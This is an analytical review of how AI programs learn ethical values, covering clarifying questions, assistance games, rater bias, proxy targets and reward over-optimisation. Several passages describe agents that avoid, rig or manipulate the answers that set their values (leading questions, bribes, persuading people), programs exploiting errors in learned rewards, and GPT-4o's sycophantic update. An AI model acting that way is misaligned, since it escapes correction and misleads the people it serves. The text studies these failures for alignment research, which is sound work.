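Whether the robot should ask also depends on its initial belief. On van Otterlo's assumptions, it should ask only if the probability that the person values the object more is between about 38% and 95%. Below that range it should take the long route without asking, and above that range it should take the short route without asking.

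In all these versions, the answer removes exactly the same uncertainty about what the person values. Programs that choose questions by how much uncertainty they remove can therefore ask pointless ones, as Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. Their method, REVOIR, uses a language model to propose what a user might want, simulate the user's answers, and estimate how much each answer would improve the result. On household tasks it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. Language models that reasoned without this calculation tended to ask fewer questions the longer they reasoned. Dong and colleagues tested a similar method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and shopping,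 and it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. One reason is that the method accounts for the stakes. In their tests, a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as correctly guessing an animal, so the same doubt justified more questions about a patient.

This is good evidence that the calculation is practical, though REVOIR's tests used language models in place of human users. Both methods also look only one question ahead. With a companion who is wrong 30% of the time, they would never ask the first cake-or-death question, because it is useless without the second.

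REVOIR also accounts for whether the user could correct a mistake afterwards. When corrections are easy, it often calculates no advantage in asking first. An ethical program could rely on later correction only for mistakes that people can undo. For example, an archive can later release a file that it wrongly withheld, but it can't take back one that it wrongly released.

Somebody also has to set the penalty for asking a question. In REVOIR the user can set it, and *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) studies how to train assistants to stay within the effort that users choose to spend. Abel and colleagues see this penalty as a safeguard. They argue that a program wouldn't perform horrible medical experiments on people to find out whether such experiments are unethical, because the experiments might carry such a large penalty. That protects people only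 if the program already assigns some probability to the experiments being very bad. And in cake or death, a high penalty for questions makes the program kill without asking.

### Agents that avoid the answer

Abel and colleagues were replying to Armstrong, whose agent has a different objective. It maximises a mixture of utility functions, weighted by how likely each one is to be correct:

$$\arg\max_a \sum_w P(w \mid D, a) \sum_u u(w)\, P(C(u) \mid w)$$

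Here $D$ is the evidence so far, $w$ is a possible world, including everything the agent will do and hear in it, and $C(u)$ means that $u$ is the correct utility function. The agent scores each world by the mixture of utility functions it would hold in that world.

Suppose the agent has worked out that its companion will say "cake". If it asks, it will value only cake and score 1 for baking one. If it doesn't ask, it keeps giving cake and death equal weight, so killing three people scores 1.5. It therefore avoids asking. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, it would give up some utility to make sure the answer was "cake". Armstrong lists ways a capable agent could get the answers it wanted, such as asking leading questions, choosing whom to ask, waiting until people were tired, and offering bribes.

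The problem gets worse if a small change to the formula makes the agent judge its future actions by its present mixture. The agent then avoids the question even when it can't predict the answer. Under that mixture, a cake counts for 0.5 and three deaths for 1.5, so asking is worth 1 on average, while killing without asking is worth 1.5.

Armstrong's remedy is a condition called "conservation of expected ethics". Whatever the agent does, the probability it expects to assign to each utility function afterwards must equal the probability it assigns to that function now. An agent that foresaw the answer "cake" would already have to believe that cake is what is valued.

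This condition isn't quite enough. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing but only one of the other, and doesn't yet know which is easier to make. If it asks, it will hear that the harder option is the right one. Cake and death remain equally likely on average, so the condition holds, but asking lowers the agent's expected score from 1.5 to 1. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any fact, including which option is easier, but says it isn't clear how to build such an agent.

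Armstrong's alternative is an agent that is indifferent to changes in its values. Whenever its utility function changes, the designer adds a constant that cancels the expected gain or loss. The agent then has no reason to resist the change, but it also has no reason to seek better values. It would sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain under its present values.

Abel and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the objective fixed. In their POMDP, the correct utility function is a fact about the world, and an answer reveals it without changing it. A program that can predict that the answer will be "cake" has already learned that baking a cake is right, so it gives killing a value of 0 and bakes a cake whether or not it asks.

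The reply succeeds against Armstrong's example, but it assumes that the program cannot change the fact it asks about. In Abel and colleagues' version, asking does not change the hidden state. Suppose instead that the program could persuade its companion to favor death, and that the designer had modelled this as changing which action is right. Persuading the companion and then killing would be worth 3 whatever the companion wanted at first, so the program would prefer this to asking an honest question. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) addresses this danger by proposing limits on how far a system may shift what people want or believe, since a system that estimates people's well-being from their behaviour and feedback can also shape their future preferences.

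### Choosing which parent to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives exact definitions of learning that an agent can't steer. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on the environment, so that the agent can discover it but not affect it. Abel and colleagues' version of cake or death meets this definition. A process is unriggable if no policy changes the average of the reward functions that the agent expects to learn. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be influenced.

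In their example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, whichever the first parent it asks recommends. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1. If the parents are sure to agree, the child can't influence the result. If each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because the odds are the same whichever parent the child asks. The child can still influence the result, since its choice of parent determines the career when the parents disagree. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose its career by choosing which parent to ask.

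Armstrong and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot on a small grid. The robot could collect money, which was rewarded under the banker reward function, or a stethoscope, which was rewarded under the doctor one. Each step reduced its reward by 0.1. They took the mother's answer as correct. The standard agent used an even mixture of the two reward functions until it asked a parent. The counterfactual agent used the reward function the mother would name if asked.

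| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Its own estimate of its reward | Its correct reward | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

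In the first row, the agent makes a pointless trip to hear an answer it could already predict. In the second, it avoids an answer it doesn't want, as in the "cake or death" problem. The process in the third row is unriggable, but the agent gets less than half of the reward it expects because it saves a few steps by asking the wrong parent.

An agent with a riggable learning process may even accept a loss under every candidate reward function. If visiting the mother carried a penalty of 1 for both bankers and doctors, the child would still go to her, because it would score 9 as a banker and 1 as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process leads to such sacrifices under some relabelling of its reward functions.

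Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by using counterfactuals. Suppose they tell an agent to maximise whatever reward they will write in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can then write its own reward and put it in the envelope. If they instead specify the reward they would have written had they never switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by tampering with the envelope. But the designers then have to define a good deal in advance, including what counts as asking. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is a drawback for an ethical program, since van Otterlo wanted programs to keep learning partly because norms change.

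### People who teach

So far the person has only answered questions. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the person as a second player who may choose to teach. The person and the robot both act and receive the same reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $a^H$ is the person's action and $a^R$ the robot's. Only the person knows $\theta$, which describes what they want. The robot's aim is to serve the person rather than copy their desires, so if it learns that someone wants coffee in the morning, it should make them coffee.

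Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of policies reduces to solving a single POMDP, with one hidden state for every combination of a world state and a value of $\theta$. The best policies depend only on the current state and the robot's belief about $\theta$, so the players don't need to remember the full history.

In their example, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, and the robot starts out thinking that all values of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The robot watches a person make two items, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so someone working alone would make two staples. But if the person makes two staples here, a robot that expects people to act as if alone would conclude only that $\theta$ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9.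 If the person instead makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person's own items are then worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more.

In the best pair of policies, the person makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. If the person makes two staples, the robot can then infer that $\theta$ is below 0.45, instead of only below 0.5. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that the robot's update depends on the person's whole policy as well as on the action it sees. A designer who is wrong about how people choose will therefore build a robot that misinterprets their choices.

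Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person steering a robot around a grid, with 500 different reward functions. The robot learned better when the person chose a path in order to teach it than when the person collected as much reward as possible. The reward-maximizing path went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while the teaching path also visited other good places. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) makes a similar case using a cooking task, in which a robot must work out the recipe a person wants. The robot learns less efficiently and is more likely to make a mistake when the person doesn't signal deliberately.

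These results assume that the two players can coordinate, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that nobody can program a person to follow an agreed policy. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raises the more basic objection that the game gives the person direct knowledge of $\theta$, when people are often unaware of many of their own preferences. This seems true of ethical values. Some of the people whom Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed about kidney allocation were unsure of their own judgements, and no teaching strategy would let them convey a number they don't have.

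### From a few goals to very many

Early versions of these games, which researchers now usually call assistance games, had fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled them up to more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. Its assistant helps a player build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. A neural network predicts the plan and the player's next actions, and the assistant uses these predictions to search for helpful moves. A standard reinforcement learning method learned to do almost nothing, because its early guesses were mostly wrong.

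People who played with the assistant rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. The assistant also learned from corrections. If it built the walls too high and the player removed a block, it removed the other extra blocks.

The results depended heavily on the model of the player. Models that assumed nearly optimal play predicted real people badly. Laidlaw and colleagues chose a model that combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded games by five people. They also warn against the shortcut of rewarding the assistant only for its own useful actions, because it might then stop the player from building so that it could do the work itself.

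The study is strong evidence that a program can help someone while it is still very uncertain about what they want. But the players had a blueprint and knew exactly which house they were building. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) argues that existing assistance games can't represent open-ended preferences that change over time, and proposes a version that can.

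In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) allow preferences to change from one round to the next. They give efficient algorithms that, over many rounds, guarantee about 63% of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a standard assumption about the limits of computation is false. The guarantee requires the whole sequence of preferences to be fixed before the game begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning to assist well has fundamental limits if a person's preferences can respond to earlier rounds, as they would with an assistant that influences what people want.

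## When human judgements depart from the intended norm

A program can learn exactly what people prefer and still break the norm its designers meant it to follow, because those people may not follow the norm themselves. Suppose the designers of a self-driving car want it to minimise deaths. They ask people about collisions in which the car can stay on course or swerve into a smaller group. When swerving would save one life, 27% of people favor it. When it would save three, 73% do. Let $c$ be the value of each life saved and $b$ the cost of swerving. The Bradley-Terry model gives

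$$c - b = \ln(0.27/0.73) = -1, \qquad 3c - b = \ln(0.73/0.27) = 1$$

so $c = 1$ and $b = 2$. These people treat swerving as being as bad as two deaths. A car with these utilities would stay on course when swerving would save one life, and more answers of the same kind would only confirm the estimate.

### Two raters and 200 collisions

Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) report a divergence of this kind in *The Ethical Decision Head*. They trained a program to take over from a self-driving car when braking can no longer prevent a collision. The program can keep the car on course, swerve left or swerve right. They wrote 200 scenarios, 160 for training and 40 for testing. Each scenario is a list of 40 numbers describing features such as the car's speed, its passengers and the pedestrians in each direction.

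A rulebook, called the codebook, gives the correct action in every scenario. In its utilitarian version, the correct action is the one that hits the fewest pedestrians. That means swerving left in 100 scenarios, staying on course in 60 and swerving right in 40. In its Kantian version, the car must always stay on course, on the principle that it may not use people as a means to an end.

Two raters from a college population, neither of whom had studied ethical theory, then compared pairs of trajectories and chose the one they considered more ethical. The researchers used these choices to fit a Bradley-Terry reward model, a neural network that scores each action in each scenario. They then trained a policy over two million simulated decisions to maximise a mixture of this learned reward (70%) and a hand-written safety reward (30%).

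The trained policy matched the utilitarian codebook in 17 of 40 tests (42.5%). When the researchers removed the raters' feedback and trained the policy on a reward from the simulated environment, accuracy peaked at 90.3%. The Kantian policy learned to stay on course every time. Mbrice and colleagues treat that result only as a check that the software works, since a program that ignored its input would do equally well.

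They conclude that the raters favoured self-sacrifice and inaction over redirecting harm, and that the model learned this preference faithfully. In their view, the model learned ethics as people practise it rather than as philosophers define it.

### Whether the policy learned the raters' ethics

To show that the policy learned the raters' ethics, we would need to compare its choices with theirs. Mbrice and colleagues don't report that comparison, how often the two raters agreed with each other, or how many pairs the raters judged. Both percentages measure agreement with the codebook. The policy could have scored badly because the raters rejected the codebook or because the reward model learned very little from them.

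The pattern of errors doesn't fit the explanation well. People who dislike redirecting harm should object to swerving in either direction, but the policy sometimes swerved right and never swerved left. Swerving left was the most common correct action, accounting for half the cases in the codebook. The policy was right in 17 of the 40 test cases. If those cases had the same mix as the full set, 20 of its 23 errors came from never swerving left.

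Describing these departures as self-sacrifice is also puzzling. The codebook's labels count only pedestrians, so a car that killed its own passengers to spare pedestrians would match the labels. When the policy departed from the labels, its action would hit more pedestrians than necessary, unless two actions tied.

The two percentages may not be comparable either. The 42.5% is a test result, while the 90.3% is the highest point on a training curve. The 90.3% can't be a score on the 40 test cases, the 160 training cases or all 200, because no whole number of correct answers would give that percentage. It could be an average over a training batch, which contained 2,048 decisions. The curve for training with feedback levelled off near 50%, so a fairer comparison is 50% with 90%. That gap is still large and suggests that the problem began with the feedback. But with only 40 test cases, the policy's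 true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from just under 30% to nearly 60%.

A shortage of data may have caused the problem. The researchers updated the reward model once every 50 training rounds, on a batch of 32 pairs. If each round was one batch of 2,048 decisions, the reward model processed only about 600 pairs in the main run. In one caption, the researchers attribute the problem to overfitting to "human preference noise", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the model faithfully learned a coherent preference.

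Other evidence makes it unlikely that people in general reject saving more lives. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* lists saving more lives among the basic preferences that people show in Moral Machine's driving dilemmas. Mbrice and colleagues limit their finding to these two raters. Their experiment is reasonable evidence that a little human feedback can move a policy away from a codebook, but weak evidence about what the raters valued. Asking both raters what the car should do in the 40 test scenarios would have been much more informative.

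### A preference for doing nothing

Mbrice and colleagues suggest that their raters showed omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by not acting. A single dilemma can't reveal this bias, because someone who keeps the car on course may dislike swerving or may want to protect the people the car would hit if it swerved.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, separate the two by describing each dilemma twice. In one example, a friend can kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. In the first description, the friend waits for your instruction, and you are asked whether you will give it. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and you are asked whether you will stop it. Someone who wants the deer's suffering to end should answer yes and then no, while someone who opposes killing it should answer no and then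 yes. Someone who answers no both times leaves things alone whatever happens to the deer, which Lee and colleagues count as omission bias.

They gave eight language models 218 dilemmas in this form. The models answered no twice in 6% to 55% of them, and larger models did so less often than smaller ones from the same family (11% against 49% for Llama 3.1, for example). Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, but it showed the opposite bias, answering yes twice, in 23% of dilemmas. Most of these models are small or old by late 2026. The researchers had also selected dilemmas on which simulated philosophers of five schools disagreed, and the average rate was 30% on these but about 12% on a sample of the rejected ones. Lee and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Cheung and colleagues in which language models showed more omission bias than people, so a designer who replaced human raters with a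 language model might make the problem worse.

The driving study could have used the same test by showing raters the same two groups of pedestrians twice, with the car heading for a different group each time. A rater who protects the same group both times cares about who dies, while one who keeps the car on course both times cares about not swerving.

Whether it is a mistake to care about not swerving depends on the intended norm. Many ethicists think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Under Mbrice and colleagues' Kantian codebook, staying on course is correct however many people die. Answers that are perfectly accurate under that codebook would therefore count as biased under their other one.

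### From "is" to "ought"

If raters reject a codebook, their preferences alone can't show which of the two a machine should follow. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, argue for this using a principle that philosophers have debated for centuries. Their argument has four steps:

1. If an argument supports a conclusion about what ought to be done, at least one of its premises must also be normative, which means that it concerns what is good, right or required.
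2. Facts about what people do, prefer or believe are not normative. "Many people find deception to be unethical" describes people, while "Lying is unethical" is a moral claim.
3. A machine that only imitates people derives its values from facts of this kind.
4. Therefore, those facts don't justify the claim that the machine ought to act on the values it has learned.

The first step relies on the idea that a valid conclusion can't contain information missing from the premises. Kim and colleagues give the example of concluding that it is ethical not to tell the truth because few people tell it. They argue that the number of liars is not evidence for or against this conclusion, so their objection doesn't depend on the conclusion being false.

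Kim and colleagues accept that adding the premise that machines ought to have our values makes the argument valid, but they think the premise is a bad one. Research shows that most people cheat a little, and a machine that copied them would do harm. People also don't want to have all the values they see in others. In the later *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) add that the premise needs its own justification, which facts about behaviour can't provide.

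The argument succeeds against anyone who justifies a system by data alone, but few designers do. Noothigattu and colleagues' voting system, for instance, also relies on the normative premise that the option with the most support is the right one, so its justification depends on whether that premise is true. Kim and colleagues doubt it, pointing out that a Pennsylvania convention in the 1830s voted 77 to 45 to deny Black men the vote. The argument also doesn't show that learned values are wrong, since a machine that imitates honest people will be honest even if its data don't justify honesty.

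### Whose judgements to learn from

Designers can supply the missing premise by choosing on ethical grounds whom the machine learns from. Kim and colleagues describe a robot wheelchair, built by Johnson and Kuipers, that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. On a crowded New York street, it might have learned to jostle people. The researchers had provided well-behaved pedestrians, so the judgement that their behaviour was worth copying came from the researchers, not the data. MedEthEx similarly learned from ethicists. Mbrice and colleagues instead excluded raters who had studied ethical theory, because they wanted untrained intuitions.

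Kim and colleagues reply that experts are not a safe choice. In the research they cite, irrelevant factors influenced professional ethicists' judgements about as much as other people's. They conclude that designers need independent principles even to evaluate the training data, although they grant that learning from people is not a fallacy when such principles validate the result. (In their own method, ethical principles supply all the norms and learning supplies only facts.)

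This reply shows that designers need some ethical standard before they start, but it can be much less precise than the numbers they want to learn. A hospital may know which of its nurses give the best care without knowing how they weigh a hygiene check against an urgent call. It can choose those nurses by professional standards and learn the weights from their work.

Designers could also restrict themselves to considered judgements, which people make after they have learned the facts and had time to think. But *Alignment to What?*, an essay on an online forum, argues that we can't say which conditions improve people's judgements without already having a standard for better judgements. If that standard is just another preference, the justification is circular, and if it isn't, preferences were not the foundation.

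That seems right about vague conditions such as being wiser or more virtuous. But a designer can check some other conditions without first deciding what the car should do, such as whether raters know how many pedestrians are in each group, or whether they give the same answer when the wording changes. These checks would exclude confused answers, but a cruel rater could still pass all of them.

A program can also treat people's judgements as evidence of what is right, without assuming that they make it right. The researchers behind MedEthEx followed W. D. Ross, who thought that the moral convictions of thoughtful, educated people play the same role in ethics as sense perceptions do in science. On this view, the program can allow for errors in people's judgements as it would for errors in a sensor.

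Suppose a program thinks there is a 50% chance that a car should stay on course. It asks a rater who says "stay" 90% of the time when staying is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. If the rater says "stay", Bayes' rule raises the probability that staying is right only to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.6} = 60\%$$

If the rater says "swerve", the probability falls to 20%. The program corrects for omission bias by giving less weight to the answer the rater tends to give anyway.

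The 90% and 60% are hard to measure, because someone has to know the right answer in a number of cases. A designer could use easy cases, such as swerving into a trash can to save ten people, but raters may be much less reliable in hard ones. Unlike thermometer readings, which we can check against other instruments, moral judgements can mostly be checked only against other moral judgements, so this reply also depends on a standard from outside the data. It is still the best of the three for an expected-utility program, since the designer has to state how far to trust each source and other people can challenge those numbers.

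### Spending as a substitute for medical need

Designers often can't measure what they care about, so they use a measurable proxy in its place. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial program that US health systems used to find the patients who most needed extra care. Its developers had trained it to predict a proxy for need, the cost of each patient's care in the following year.

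This seems reasonable, since sicker patients usually cost more. The program also didn't use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median risk score, for example, Black patients cost an average of $5,147 and white patients $4,995.

Yet Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score that led to automatic enrolment in the care programme, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. This was because the health system spent less on Black patients, by $1,801 per year, than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust and discrimination by doctors could all contribute. More accurate predictions of cost would not have helped, because the costs understated Black patients' needs.

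Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the cut-off. This raised the proportion of Black patients among those enrolled automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new programs in the same way on different targets:

| Target | Black patients in the highest-risk group | Share of all costs from that group |
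|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients but made the program worse at finding expensive patients. A designer who judged the two programs by how well they predicted costs would therefore have chosen the more biased one. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* observes that cost would have passed the usual validity checks as a well-measured proxy.

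Doctors' review corrected little of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the health system had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each level of risk would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The developer, Optum, repeated the analysis and got the same results, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. It worked with the researchers to find other variables that reduced the bias by 84%, though it called their conclusion "misleading". New York regulators told its parent company to show there was no problem or stop using the program, as the Star Tribune reported in *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). Researchers have since developed ways to compare possible targets before training a full model. *Detecting, Characterizing,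 and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents one that needed only 1,024 patient records to find the least biased of three targets in a similar case.

The driving codebook also uses a proxy. Mbrice and colleagues describe its aim as minimising total casualties, but it counts only pedestrian casualties. A policy that matched it perfectly would sacrifice any number of passengers to save one pedestrian.

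### Exploiting errors in a learned reward

A learned reward can be accurate for most actions and still mislead a program that searches for the highest score, because the program may find one of the few actions whose learned reward is far too high. Researchers use the term over-optimisation for cases where pursuing a learned reward further makes the true result worse.

Some disappointment is inevitable, because plans with high learned utilities tend to have errors in their favour. Suppose each plan's learned utility is its true utility plus an independent random error, and the true utilities and errors are normally distributed with the same spread. If a plan's learned utility is 10 points above average, its expected true utility is only 5 points above average. If the errors have twice the spread of the true utilities, it is only 2 points above average. But plans with higher learned utilities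 are still better on average, so errors like these would never make further searching harmful.

In practice it can be harmful. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this with language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of the human and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against the smaller models and measured how the true reward changed.

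In the simplest method, best-of-$n$, the language model writes $n$ answers and the learned reward selects one. Gao and colleagues found that the gain in true reward followed the formula

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $d$ measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones. It is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The true reward is highest at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and then falls.

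For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, choosing the best of 6 answers gains about 0.7 and choosing the best of 150 gains 1. Choosing the best of 10,000 gains only 0.8, even though the selected answer has a higher learned reward. Gao and colleagues derived the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, then tested it with up to 60,000. This test makes the formula more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards, although a model stood in for the human.

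Some errors do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that is too high by the same amount for every answer, which leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) says the dangerous case is a bad answer that scores higher than the best one. In an example from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers that contained apologies. A program that maximised this reward could improve its score by apologising more, whether or not the rest of the answer was good.

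More data helps, but slowly. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the limit on the KL divergence. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, optimising harder brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. If the formula holds that far, a designer who has 1,000 comparisons and wants to double the gain would need a trillion, because $\log M$ has to be four times as large. The formula fitted their experiments very well, with up to 300,000 comparisons and another large model in the role of the human.

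An ethical program trained on a few hundred comparisons should therefore do relatively little optimising. It could choose among a handful of plans that professionals already consider acceptable instead of searching through thousands of unusual ones. Designers should also look at more than an overall score. *CriticHack* (2026) describes cases in which robots trained on learned rewards completed more tasks while one specific kind of failure became more common.

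Over-optimisation may also explain the driving policy. During training, the learned reward levelled off while the policy's utility by the codebook's standard kept falling. We would see this if the policy were exploiting errors in the reward model, but we might also see it if the policy were faithfully learning from raters who rejected the codebook. Asking the raters to judge the final policy would help to distinguish these explanations, since they should approve of it if it learned their values and dislike it if it exploited errors.

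### A chatbot that pleased its users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's published standard for its models, the Model Spec, explicitly discourages sycophancy, so the model's behaviour clearly departed from an intended norm.

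OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how a model update led to sycophancy. The company trains its models on a weighted combination of rewards, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

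A small example shows how adding a reward can do this. Suppose an honest answer scores 1 on the main reward and 0 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have weight $w$ and the main reward has weight $1 - w$, the flattering answer wins when

$$0.6(1 - w) + 0.9w > 1 - w, \quad \text{that is, if } w > 0.31.$$

The main reward still ranks the honest answer higher, but it no longer has enough weight to decide.

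OpenAI's pre-release tests mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. It began withdrawing the update four days after the release started. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It described its explanation as an early assessment and couldn't say how much each change had contributed. Even so, this is stronger evidence than the driving study provides that people's approval can lead a system away from its designers' norm, because OpenAI did measure the approval.

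In a later case, a reward encouraged a habit that nobody had intended. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced this to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward favored answers containing these words over answers to the same task without them. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of those that mentioned goblins.

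The habit also spread to answers without that personality, even though the reward applied only to answers with it. OpenAI thinks later training on the models' own answers helped spread it. The company removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool to suppress the goblins.

Users' complaints about GPT-5.1's overfamiliar style prompted OpenAI to begin investigating its verbal habits. By contrast, the first users to try the sycophantic update gave the company a reason to release it.

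## Fixing some norms by hand and testing what was learned

Designers who don't want to leave every norm to the data can write some into the program by hand. Van Otterlo would do this with a profession's code of ethics, turning it into rules that training can't alter. But the program combines these rules with learned numbers when it makes a decision, so a change in a number can stop a rule from having any effect, even though its wording stays the same.

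Suppose an archive's code forbids exposing people's private affairs. The designer writes three lines:

- `t(_)::private(F) :- letters(F)` leaves the algorithm to learn how often a file of letters contains private material.
- `harm(F) :- open(F), private(F)` is a fixed rule that opening a private file causes harm.
- `utility(harm(F), -1000)` is a fixed penalty.

If opening a useful file is worth 5, the program opens letters whenever the learned probability is below 0.5%. Suppose the training records cover 40 files of business letters, none of them private. The learned probability is then zero. The rule and the penalty are still in the program but have no effect, so it opens every file of letters it finds, including love letters.

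Some rules don't have this weakness because they don't depend on any learned number. Van Otterlo's archive program, for example, requires that each document go to one researcher and that no researcher get more than one. Both constraints held before and after training moved the Area 51 document from Carol to Dan. A designer can protect a norm this way if the program can directly observe whether it applies, as with a donor's written condition that a file stay closed until 2050. Most of a code of ethics is vaguer than that. Van Otterlo lists translating vague codes into exact logic as an open problem, along with choosing between the several codes that archives and libraries already have.

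### A fixed task and learned ethics

Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, divide the model the other way round. The designer writes the reward for a task, such as fetching milk, and an algorithm learns an ethical term from records of how ordinary people behave. These records are easy to collect because the people don't have to be doing the same task.

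From the records, the algorithm estimates $P_H(a \mid s)$, the probability that a person in state $s$ takes action $a$. It compares this with the agent's current probability, $P_Q(a \mid s)$, and adds a shaping term to the task reward:

$$H(s,a) = \begin{cases} -c_n D & \text{if } P_Q(a \mid s) > P_H(a \mid s) \text{ and } P_H(a \mid s) < \tau_n \\ +c_p D & \text{if } P_Q(a \mid s) < P_H(a \mid s) \text{ and } P_H(a \mid s) > \tau_p \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

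$D$ is the KL divergence of the agent's policy from the human one in that state, $\sum_{a} P_Q \ln (P_Q/P_H)$. The threshold $\tau_n$ is close to 0 and $\tau_p$ is high, so the agent receives a penalty for things people hardly ever do and a bonus for things they nearly always do. The designer sets the weights $c_n$ and $c_p$.

Suppose a baby is lying in a robot's path. The robot currently drives over the baby 80% of the time and goes around it 20% of the time, while people go around 95% of the time. Then $D$ is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.05) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.95) = 1.91. If both weights are 1, driving over the baby loses 1.91 and going around gains 1.91, which together outweigh a detour that reduces the reward by 2. But $D$ shrinks as the robot becomes more like people. Once it drives over the baby only 10% of the time, $D$ is 0.02, and the shorter route earns more reward again. The weights therefore have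 to be large compared with the reward the robot can get from the task by misbehaving.

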